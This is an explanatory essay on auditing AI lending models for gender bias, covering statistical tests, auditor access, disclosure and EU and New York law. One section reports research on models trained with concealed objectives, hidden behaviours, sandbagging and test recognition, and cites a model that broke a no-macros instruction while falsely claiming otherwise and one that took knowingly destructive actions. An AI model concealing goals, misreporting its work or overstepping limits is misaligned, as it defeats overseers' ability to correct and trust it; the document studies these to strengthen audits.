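Perceived unfairness doesn't always change behaviour. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments, with 368, 713 and 416 people, in which participants applied repeatedly for simulated loans. They could pay to try to improve their credit scores, and could stop at any time after the first application. In the first experiment, an unfair model approved one group 20 percentage points less often than another at the same credit score. Across the experiments, people in the disadvantaged group rated the model less fair, but they kept applying and trying to improve as much as people facing a fair model did. A bank therefore can't conclude from steady applications that applicants think its model is fair.

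### Reading an explanation for signs of bias

If an explanation attributes part of a result to gender, the officer should first check what the tool measures, because some versions of SHAP assign importance to attributes that the model never received. Even if the explanation is faithful and the model did use gender, the officer still doesn't know whether gender decided the case. For example, a deduction of 0.1 points makes no difference to an applicant who is two points above the threshold. One file also doesn't show which gender benefits overall.

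If gender is missing from the explanation, that shows even less. The model may use a proxy, the tool may have divided the effect among several inputs, or the display may not have been designed to show what the model used. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, which is worse than the 94.8% it would have scored by predicting that everyone would pass.

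The researchers showed eight of its predictions to 83 people in three groups. The first group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had developed the model. The second also saw accuracy figures, and the third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and details of similar candidates. All the information was true, but none of it identified which inputs the model had used. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other participants, and trusted it more than the first group did. Of the 28 people in the first group, 12 raised concerns about race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out that the model used only those two facts. Participants could easily mistake the many details about the candidate for the model's reasons.

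The next question depends on what the officer sees.

| On the screen | What it shows | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, with points added or deducted | The model used gender, if the explanation is faithful | Would the result change if only the gender changed? |
| A women's college, with points deducted | The model used the college | Do women from these colleges repay less often than other women? |
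| Points for other inputs only | The tool gave little or no credit to gender | Could other inputs stand in for gender, and do results differ between women and men? |
| Gender among the applicant's details, without points | The bank has recorded it | Does the model receive it as an input? |

When an officer finds that gender changed a result, and the model works by adding up points, the officer can recalculate the score without the gender term and use that as a stated reason for overriding the refusal. The officer shouldn't just approve a few more women at random, because that replaces one set of mistakes with another. The bank still has to find the other applicants who lost points in the same way, including those whose files nobody questioned.

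## Auditing the model's behaviour

To find every applicant who lost points because of her gender, the bank has to test the model on a large set of applications. Such an audit shows how often the model is wrong and whether its errors fall more on women than on men. It doesn't require a correct description of the model's reasons, because an effect of gender shows up in a count of decisions even if a language model leaves it out of its written reasoning. For a reliabilist, such counts are a large part of what can justify trust.

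### From a requirement to a report

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical test of a stated requirement. They write the requirement as a function $g$ of the model $f$, and the model complies if $g(f) \le 0$. If approval rates for women and men may differ by at most $\eta$, then

$$g(f)=\bigl|P(\text{approve}\mid\text{woman})-P(\text{approve}\mid\text{man})\bigr|-\eta$$

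With a limit of 5 percentage points, a model that approves 40% of women and 60% of men has a $g$ of 15 points and fails. The audit then takes five steps:

1. **State the requirement.** It needs a number and a group of applicants, and the auditor should fix both before seeing any results.
2. **Choose the cases.** They should resemble the model's real work, since Karvonen and Marks found bias with realistic prompts that simple ones had not revealed.
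3. **Run the tests.** The auditor records every decision, including those that raise no concern.
4. **Estimate the uncertainty.** A different sample would have given a somewhat different result, and the auditor has to work out how different.
5. **Report the result.** The report should identify the version of the model, the cases, the tests, the margins of error and what the auditor was allowed to examine.

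The auditor also has to decide what to presume when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the limit is 5 points and the auditor measures a gap of 6 points in a sample of 500 women and 500 men. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 0 to 12. The model passes if the auditor presumes that it complies until the evidence shows otherwise, and fails if the auditor presumes the opposite. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in law. Under a presumption of compliance, a bank that suspects its model exceeds the limit would prefer a small sample, because a small sample rarely proves a violation.

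### Changing only the applicant's gender

The bank's three-input model can't react to gender directly, because gender isn't one of its inputs. But suppose the bank is considering a language model that reads the whole application, including the applicant's name. An auditor takes 1,000 applications, makes a copy of each with only the gender changed, and submits both versions. In 970 pairs, the model makes the same decision for both versions. In 25 of the remaining 30, it approves the man and refuses the woman, and in the other five it does the reverse.

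If gender had no systematic effect, each of the 30 flips would be as likely to go against the man as against the woman. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5, in either direction, is

$$2\sum_{k=25}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{30}\approx 0.0003$$

or about 3 in 10,000. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used. Counting both directions matters, because an auditor who expects bias against women may be wrong. In their loan task, five of the seven language models approved women slightly more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and mostly didn't cite gender as a reason.

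The 30 flips lower the approval rate for women by 2 percentage points (20 in 1,000), with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 3.1 points. So the auditor can be confident that the model disadvantages women, but somewhat less confident that the effect exceeds a limit of, say, 1 point.

If a model always gives the same answer to the same file, even one flip proves that gender changed a decision. The calculation is then needed only to show that women lose overall. Language models can give different answers to identical files, so some flips may be noise. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that some models for selecting job applicants reacted about as strongly to unrelated changes as to changes in race or gender. An auditor can test for this with an irrelevant change, such as replacing one man's name with a similar one. If that flips 28 decisions,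 a total of 30 for gender is unremarkable. The split of 25 to 5 would still be evidence of bias, since random flips should go both ways about equally.

The edits can mislead, because a new first name may suggest a different class or ethnicity as well as a different gender. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model screen their proposed edits for such side effects, and it rejected 42% of the details they had planned to test.

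Testing many details also increases the risk of false alarms. An auditor who tests 100 details that have no effect, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, can expect about five false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of details tested. The gender result passes the corrected threshold for 100 details (5 in 10,000) but not for 200 (2.5 in 10,000).

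### Comparing women and men as groups

A model that deducts points for women's colleges can still pass the paired test. Changing "Mr" to "Ms" doesn't change the college, so both versions of the application lose the same points. To detect this, the auditor has to compare the outcomes of women's and men's unaltered applications.

Suppose the 1,000 applications came from 500 women and 500 men, and the bank knows who would have repaid.

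| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Would have repaid, but refused | 120 of 300 (40%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |
| Would not have repaid, but approved | 20 of 200 (10%) | 45 of 200 (22.5%) |

The approval gap alone doesn't show its cause, but the error rates are evidence against an innocent one, such as more women applying for loans they couldn't afford. Equal numbers of women and men would have repaid, but the model refused 40% of those women and only 15% of those men. It also made the opposite mistake, approving applicants who would default, more often for men.

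Changing gender alone moved approvals by about 2 points, but the gap between the groups is 20 points, so most of it must come from other details in the files. To find which ones, the auditor could run a paired test that replaces each women's college with a mixed one of similar standing, or compare women and men with similar incomes and debts.

| What is happening | Paired test on gender | Group comparison |
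|---|---|---|
| The model marks down female names | Flips, mostly against women | A gap, if the effect is large enough to measure |
| The model marks down women's colleges | No flips | A gap |
| The women who applied had lower incomes | No flips | A gap in approvals, perhaps with similar error rates |
| The model refuses some women and as many men because of gender | Flips in both directions | No gap |

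The paired test is much more precise because each application serves as its own comparison. With 1,000 files, its margin of error was about 1 point, compared with about 6 points for the approval gap. A group comparison of this size could easily miss a direct effect of 2 points.

Error rates are also harder to obtain than approval rates, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could use loans from a period when it lent more freely, though applicants may have changed since. Or it could approve a small random sample of applicants the model refuses and see whether they repay, which costs money but gives the most direct evidence.

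### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the bank requires that the language model never approve an application without proof of income. An auditor submits 300 applications without it, and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

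If an audit finds no failures, the upper limit for the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases tested. The rate could still be as high as about 10% after 30 cases, or about 0.1% after 3,000. If the bank received 50,000 applications without proof of income each year, a 1% failure rate would mean 500 improper approvals a year.

The 300 cases also have to be independent and typical. An auditor who takes three applications and makes 100 near-copies of each learns little more than the original three would have shown. Failures may also be concentrated in a small group. If the model failed on half the applications from people paid in a foreign currency, and they made up 2% of the total, its overall failure rate would be 1%. A random sample of 300 would include only about six of them, and the model would have a 5% chance of handling them all correctly. An auditor who suspects such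 a problem should take a larger sample from that group.

No number of test cases without a problem can prove that the problem never occurs. An auditor could read the three-input model's formula and work out what it does with every possible application. That isn't practical for a large neural network, which is one reason auditors ask for more than the ability to submit queries.

### What auditors need to see

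*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. These are the main ones:

| Access | What an auditor of the loan model could do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit applications and record the decisions | What causes them, and what untried applications would bring out |
| The model's internals | Look for signals of gender inside the model, alter them, or train the model further | Why the developers built it as they did |
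| Training data and documentation | Check whether the model learned from biased past decisions, and which flaws its developers already knew about | How the finished model behaves |

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries alone are not enough. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they think of. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also reveal little about which part of a system caused a failure. The obvious remedy is therefore to train the system on the failed examples, but that may not prevent failures on others.

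With access to the internals, auditors can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, instead of guessing. They can also train a model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer had suppressed return. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If auditors found no detector that could tell from a model's internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' politics than a set of even-handed answers. However, a better detector might still be able to tell.

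Karvonen and Marks neutralised the internal patterns that corresponded to race and gender in four models. The gaps in interview rates then usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. This worked where written warnings against discrimination had failed. Most of the models lost little performance on a standard test of general knowledge, but one lost 3.7 points. Making this change requires access to a model's internals, which queries don't provide.

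Developers have resisted wider access. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. To address concerns about leaks, they point to existing practice in finance and nuclear inspection. Auditors could work at the developer's premises, or run their tests through an interface that never releases the model.

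Cen and Alur make a more careful case for queries. They argue that the same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so auditors can't determine how the finished model behaves by examining either one. Queries provide evidence about the model the bank will use. They also protect trade secrets, cost less, and let auditors use the same test on models of different designs. Cen and Alur therefore treat query access as the minimum for any audit, and think full access is often unnecessary.

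They don't claim that queries are always enough. One of their examples is Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. Facebook's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and other low-quality material, but the public didn't learn this until a whistleblower revealed it in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weights could have questioned them much earlier.

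The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the access an auditor needs depends on the requirement being audited. Querying the loan model is enough to measure whether it approves women less often than men, but query results are poor evidence that a model will never do something or that its developers took reasonable care.

### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well audits work by training a fault into a model and asking auditors to find it. In 2025 Anthropic ran such an exercise with a language model that had a hidden objective. The model had learned to do whatever it predicted would score highly with its reward model, a second system that rates answers during training, and to conceal this.

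*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired the objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly shared. These ranged from a harmless preference for recipes with chocolate to a harmful aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases. An auditor could easily notice the preference for chocolate without discovering what connected it to the lack of medical advice.

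Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams in the exercise found the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success in earlier audits of this model relied crucially on access to its training data. This supports Casper and colleagues' view that auditors need more than the ability to query a model, but the evidence comes from one model, whose training data happened to contain documents describing the fault.

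Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same task to AI auditors, with a new tool for reading a model's internals. In this tool, one language model describes a snapshot of the internal activity in words, and another tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. AI auditors with this tool could identify the hidden objective without seeing any training data. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of its internal activity that mentioned known biases of reward models. The researchers had extended the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, but they checked it against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

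Access to more training data didn't always help the AI auditors. Auditors that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the invented study almost immediately. Those that could search all the data did worse because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and spent their time there.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. The models had also been trained not to confess to them. An AI auditor investigated each model repeatedly with different tools, submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and succeeded if any of them was right.

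The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and only needed to query the audited model, using a second language model to write many varied openings for it to continue. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or altered internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the hardest models, no tool added more than about 2 percentage points.

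One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model, the auditor found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight when it could also see which concepts were active inside the model. But two of the query-only tools led it to the answer in 15 of 16 runs. Some evidence from inside the model was misleading. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, it often reported faults it didn't have, and the auditor investigated them.

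These results measure the auditor and its tools together. The AI auditor sometimes left a useful tool unused or misread the right evidence, so a better auditor might gain more from the same access. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report that human experts looking for models that hid their abilities also misjudged most of them, even with access to internals, though permission to train the models helped.

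### What looking inside has added

In audits of models that developers intended to release, internals have been most useful for finding out why a model did something. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Behavioural tests could reveal this but not its cause. Descriptions of the model's internals showed that it represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to a batch of faulty training data, in which someone had translated foreign-language questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The audit needed access to outputs to find the problem, internals to suggest a cause, and training data to confirm it.

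Internals can also help distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was told not to use macros (reusable shortcuts in computer code). It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. Anyone who read the code closely could see the contradiction, but only the internals suggested that the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work. Similarly, Anthropic reports that its later model Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its internal activity during those actions indicated awareness that they were transgressions.

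Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their descriptions often contain false claims. One description of a passage on Korean history, for example, named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. The descriptions are more reliable on broad themes than on details, and claims that recur are more reliable than those that appear once. An auditor should therefore use the descriptions as leads and confirm them by other means, as the researchers did with the Russian answers.

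### What a passed audit leaves open

An audit of the model alone doesn't cover the system in which people use it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models with the same added instructions for helping users verify answers. One model's score for supporting verification rose to the maximum, while another's didn't change. So a safeguard that worked with the bank's old model may do nothing for its new one. And if loan officers overrule the model's refusals more often for men than for women, the bank will treat the groups differently even if the model does not. The bank should therefore compare final decisions as well as the model's recommendations.

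Auditors also miss faults that nobody thought to look for. Arcuschin and colleagues reduce this problem by having a language model propose details to test. In the loan task, this revealed that some models favoured applicants with better English or a more formal writing style by 2 to 5 percentage points, usually without citing either as a reason. A bank that had tested only for race and gender would have missed this bias, which could lead to immigrants losing loans. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 different ways, their system detected 34. But in ordinary use it can find only biases related to the details the language model proposes, so the bank should also test ideas from loan officers and applicants who complain.

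The results apply to one version of the model, so the bank has to repeat the audit after every change, including a new set of instructions. It can limit the work by running the old and new versions on the same files. If their decisions differ on 40 of 1,000 applications, an auditor can read all 40 and see whether the change disadvantaged women or men. This check is needed even when few decisions change, because all of the changes could affect the same group.

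Recent language models are also hard to audit because they can often recognise when someone is testing them. Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that audits by query suit AI systems because staff can misrepresent how they make decisions, whereas an AI system's results are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. This is true of the three-input model, but it is no longer a safe assumption about language models, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in an audit than it is in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of recognition on most of their tests, often when the model's output didn't mention it.

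It is unclear how often a model's recognition that it is being tested distorts an audit's results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are being tested. This is only partly reassuring, because models may recognise a test without saying so, and the evidence doesn't cover those cases. The same paper describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

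More realistic tests help. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that AI auditors can make simulated situations substantially more realistic by choosing their actions more carefully and copying the software that real users have. A bank can do this more easily than most auditors because it can submit real past applications in the same format it uses every day. It can also avoid testing altogether by comparing the model's live decisions across groups, but by then any bias will already have harmed real applicants.

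## Telling users and the public what is known

Once an audit finds a bias, the bank has to decide whom to tell and how. Loan officers need the result to judge how far to rely on the model, applicants need it to decide whether to challenge a refusal, and the public needs it to decide whether the bank should use the model at all. The audit can't help any of them calibrate their trust if the report stays in the compliance department or if they can't understand it.

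### What officers, applicants and the public need

Philosophers disagree about who should receive explanations. Robbins has argued that they should go to the person using the model, such as a loan officer. A loan applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income usually can't tell whether that was a good reason to refuse her. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, replies that officers need explanations to decide for themselves whether to accept a recommendation, while applicants need them because they expect fair treatment and can't tell from an unexplained refusal whether they got it. An applicant may need an explanation even if it isn't enough for her to judge whether she was treated fairly.

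Officers, applicants and the public also need different facts from the same audit. In the audit described earlier, the model approved 500 of the 1,000 applications and refused the other 500.

| Reader | Decision they face | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Which recommendations to check | The model was wrong in 165 of 500 refusals and 65 of 500 approvals |
| Refused applicant | Whether to challenge the refusal | The reasons for her own refusal, and who can review it |
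| The public | Whether to accept the bank's use of the model | Among people who would have repaid, the model refused 40% of women and 15% of men |

An officer with time to check only some of the files should start with the refusals. The public also needs the same comparison for the bank's final decisions, because people have to trust the officers and the model together.

People don't always ask for the information that would help them. The laypeople Jin and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how well a model performed and which features mattered most. Some also asked about the size of its training data, endorsements and the company's reputation. One participant thought a larger dataset made an AI more experienced, but a model trained on a million biased lending decisions would learn the bias more thoroughly than one trained on a thousand.

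### Why publishing the report is not enough

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that audits should help people trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. For example, investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions would have been better off trusting him less.

In O'Neill's view, an audit is meant to give an institution a reason to behave well and to give outsiders evidence about whether to trust it. She thinks many systems of accountability do badly at providing that evidence. Medical consent forms, for example, protect doctors from liability, but many patients can't understand them. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) describes transparency as only putting material in the public domain. People also have to be able to find, understand and assess it.

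A report can be easy to understand but impossible to assess. The statement "Our model is fair," for example, gives readers nothing to check. O'Neill makes a similar point about school league tables, which are simple to read but based on the assumption that exam grades in every subject are equivalent. Readers given a single fairness score for the loan model would also not see the choice behind it, such as whether to compare approval rates or error rates.

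Publication can also make reports less candid. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* takes up O'Neill's warning that people may write blandly or evasively when they know their words will be public. The auditor could write a detailed report for the bank and its regulator, and a short one for everyone else. But O'Neill also warns against giving professionals an audit and the public mere publicity. To prevent that, the auditor should sign both versions and list in the short one every requirement that the model failed.

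O'Neill's evidence about trust itself is less convincing. In 2009 she said public trust had declined while accountability increased, but by 2017 she thought polls showed little recent change. Neither trend would show that accountability causes distrust.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter (2020), in *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, distinguishes claims made about an algorithm from claims made by it. "The model is 77% accurate" is a claim about the loan model, while "this applicant will probably not repay" is a claim by it. A public report mostly concerns claims about the model, and a vague one can be accurate but useless:

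> An independent auditor has completed a comprehensive fairness review of our lending model. The model is 77% accurate. The full 140-page report is on our website.

Every sentence could be true of a model that failed its audit. A better report would be:

> Our lending model failed a fairness test in October 2026. We require its approval rates for women and men to be within 5 percentage points of each other. The test used 1,000 past applications, and the model approved 200 of 500 women and 300 of 500 men. Among people who would have repaid, it refused 120 of 300 women and 45 of 300 men. We don't yet know why. The test did not compare applicants by race or age. An outside firm that we paid chose the applications and ran the test. Until we fix the model, a loan officer will review every refusal. If we refused you a loan, you can ask any branch for the reasons and a new decision.

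The second version lets a reader recalculate the approval rates and see that the model missed the requirement by 15 points. Refused applicants can also learn from it what they can do. A journalist or consumer group would still need the detailed report to check whether the applications were typical.

### Experiments on disclosing limits

In a 2026 experiment, people who had read about a model's limits trusted it slightly more, though a company might worry that admitting those limits would put people off using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, preregistered their hypotheses and asked 418 UK adults to rate a model's assessments of skin lesions. Each participant saw 15 cases, each with an image of the lesion, the model's melanoma score, a score for how familiar the case was to the model, and a map of the pixels that had most influenced the model.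 Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, both from 0 to 100. The participants with the most accurate estimates earned a bonus.

Beforehand, each of the five groups received a different introduction:

- no examples
- two examples of confident predictions
- two examples of unconfident predictions
- one example of each
- one example of each, and a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same

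Average trust in the predictions was about 73 in the group that received the warning and 67 in the group that saw no examples. The researchers had expected the warning to improve calibration, but when they compared people's trust with six measures of the model's performance, calibration differed significantly between these two groups on only three. In a final questionnaire about the system as a whole, the groups' trust did not differ significantly after the researchers accounted for earlier differences between participants, such as their general inclination to trust AI.

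The warning may not have caused the higher ratings, because the group that received it had also seen examples. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw one example of each kind without the warning. That group's average was about 71, and the 2-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The study measured ratings, not whether people would have followed the model's advice.

People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because the researchers did not tell them the correct diagnoses. The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the measures of the model's performance. Ventura and colleagues think this shows that people still noticed how well the model was doing. But most of those measures also differed between the sets, so the distances would have varied even if everyone had given the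 same trust rating. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

A more specific disclosure had a clearer effect in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 160 people estimated the calories in pictures of food over 15 rounds. In each round, they chose one of four answers, then saw the AI's answer and an explanation. They ticked a box if they thought the AI could estimate better than they could, and decided whose answer to submit. They gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. The AI was right in 11 rounds.

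One group saw short explanations. The other three saw longer ones that emphasised the AI's uncertainty, its decision process or possible bias. One of the bias explanations disclosed that the people who had labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry were all from Western populations, and that none was listed as a chef.

The researchers counted trust as appropriate if a participant's belief about whether they or the AI was better matched both their choice and the facts. This was the case when, for example, a participant thought the AI was better and chose its answer, and that answer was at least as close to the correct one as their own.

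| Share of rounds | Short explanation | Uncertainty | Process | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 41.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| Good choice that contradicted the person's belief | 32.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 21.8% |
| Bad choice that contradicted the person's belief | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Too little trust | 12.3% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Too much trust | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 8.8% |

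Appropriate trust was 13 points more common with explanations about bias than with short ones, a statistically significant difference. Length can't explain this, because the other two kinds of long explanation made little difference. But people's choices improved much less. The share of rounds in which they chose an answer at least as good as the alternative (the sum of the first two rows) rose only from 74.5% to 77.0%. Most of the gain in appropriate trust came from choices matching stated beliefs more often. Some of the earlier mismatches may not have been real, because anyone who forgot to tick the box was counted as thinking they were better than the AI.

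The explanations that emphasised uncertainty did the most to build and restore people's reported trust, although they barely changed how often trust was appropriate.

Neither experiment tested loan officers, but the calorie study suggests attaching a disclosure to the cases it concerns. A warning that the model learned from only 40 applicants paid in a foreign currency would help an officer choose which files to check, unlike a general warning that the model can make mistakes. Specific disclosures can also make a model easier to anticipate. In Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, people found the model more predictable after learning both that it was biased and which colleges women mostly attended, even without explanations of its predictions.

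### Legal duties to explain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's top court interpreted this right in February 2025. The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria ran an automated check of her credit. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

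A company that uses an automated credit assessment must explain the decision well enough for the person to understand and challenge it, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests.

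Under the judgment, a company may be able to meet this duty with a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. Just handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. This standard is close to O'Neill's demand for intelligible evidence. But an applicant who can't run the model can't check whether the explanation is true, so a regulator may have to test it for her.

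An earlier ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA weakens a bank's defence that its loan officers, not its model, make the decisions. Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under this ruling, calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The case concerned a score from an outside agency, but a bank whose officers accept nearly every recommendation from its own model would also find it hard to argue that a person had decided.

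The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must tell the businesses that use such a system how accurate it is and when it may cause harm. They must also design it so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and stay alert to the danger of relying too much on it. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the business for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

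The EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the deadline for credit models and other systems on the same list is now December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and that the duties are unchanged. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), has the whole Act in effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments mostly provided more time. A bank shouldn't put off preparing explanations because of the delay, since the right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act from the oversight duties, and the GDPR already applies.

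### The New York City audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias within the year before use. Employers must also publish a summary, with selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and notify candidates. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

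Few employers appear to publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An applicant who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

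In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Trust in auditors

O'Neill jokes that managers think a good auditor is one who comes promptly, signs anything and goes away. A bank that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for one like that, and the auditor may hope to be hired again the next year.

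The value of a pass depends on how often the auditor fails bad models. Suppose 700 of 1,000 lending models meet a requirement and 300 don't.

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes models that meet the requirement | 665 of 700 | 700 of 700 |
| Passes models that don't | 30 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Share of passed models that meet it | 96% | 72% |

Before any audit, a model picked at random has a 70% chance of meeting the requirement. A pass from the lenient auditor raises this only to 72%, but both auditors might issue the same certificate. People who trust the two certificates equally trust the lenient auditor's too much. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, their trust is unwarranted because a worse model would have received the same certificate.

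Auditors could publish the share of models they fail, though a low share might only mean their clients build good models. A regulator could test auditors more directly by sending each one models with planted faults and reporting how many of the faults it finds.

A bank can also get a pass from a strict auditor by commissioning several audits and publishing only one that its model passes. If a model that breaks a requirement has a 20% chance of passing any one audit by luck, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent audits ($1-0.8^5$). To prevent selective publication, a regulator could require banks to register each audit before it begins and publish the result.

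Choosing a narrow requirement is harder to detect. A bank whose model deducts points from applicants who attended women's colleges could commission only the paired test, which misses such deductions. It could then truthfully advertise that an auditor had tested the model for gender bias. A regulator or consumer group is more likely than the bank to insist that the auditor also compare women's and men's results.

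Auditors would have less reason to please the bank if a regulator assigned them and paid them from a fee on all lenders. The regulator should also see the full results, including failed tests and the applications the auditor used. Publishing everything could expose applicants' private details and let developers train their models on the test questions, but outside researchers could check the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

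### When an audit report expires

New York's law treats an audit as valid for a year, which is far too long for a language model that its supplier updates every month. The three-input model changes only when the bank changes it, but the people who apply for loans may change, so its audit can also become outdated. An audit report should therefore have an expiry date and a list of events that end its validity sooner.

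| Event | What the bank should repeat |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model, or new instructions for it | The whole audit |
| A new type of loan or applicant | The whole audit, on cases of that type |
| A large change in interest rates or unemployment | Error rates, because different people will now repay |
| Officers start overriding the model much more or less often | The comparison of final decisions |
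| A complaint reveals a fault that the audit missed | The tests that should have caught it, after improving them |

Some parts of a report can go out of date before others. Suppose interest rates double but the bank doesn't change its model. If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, a test that changes only the applicant's gender will give the same results on the old files as before. But the old figures for how many creditworthy applicants the model refuses may now be wrong. New figures will take months to collect, so the report should mark the old ones as out of date in the meantime.

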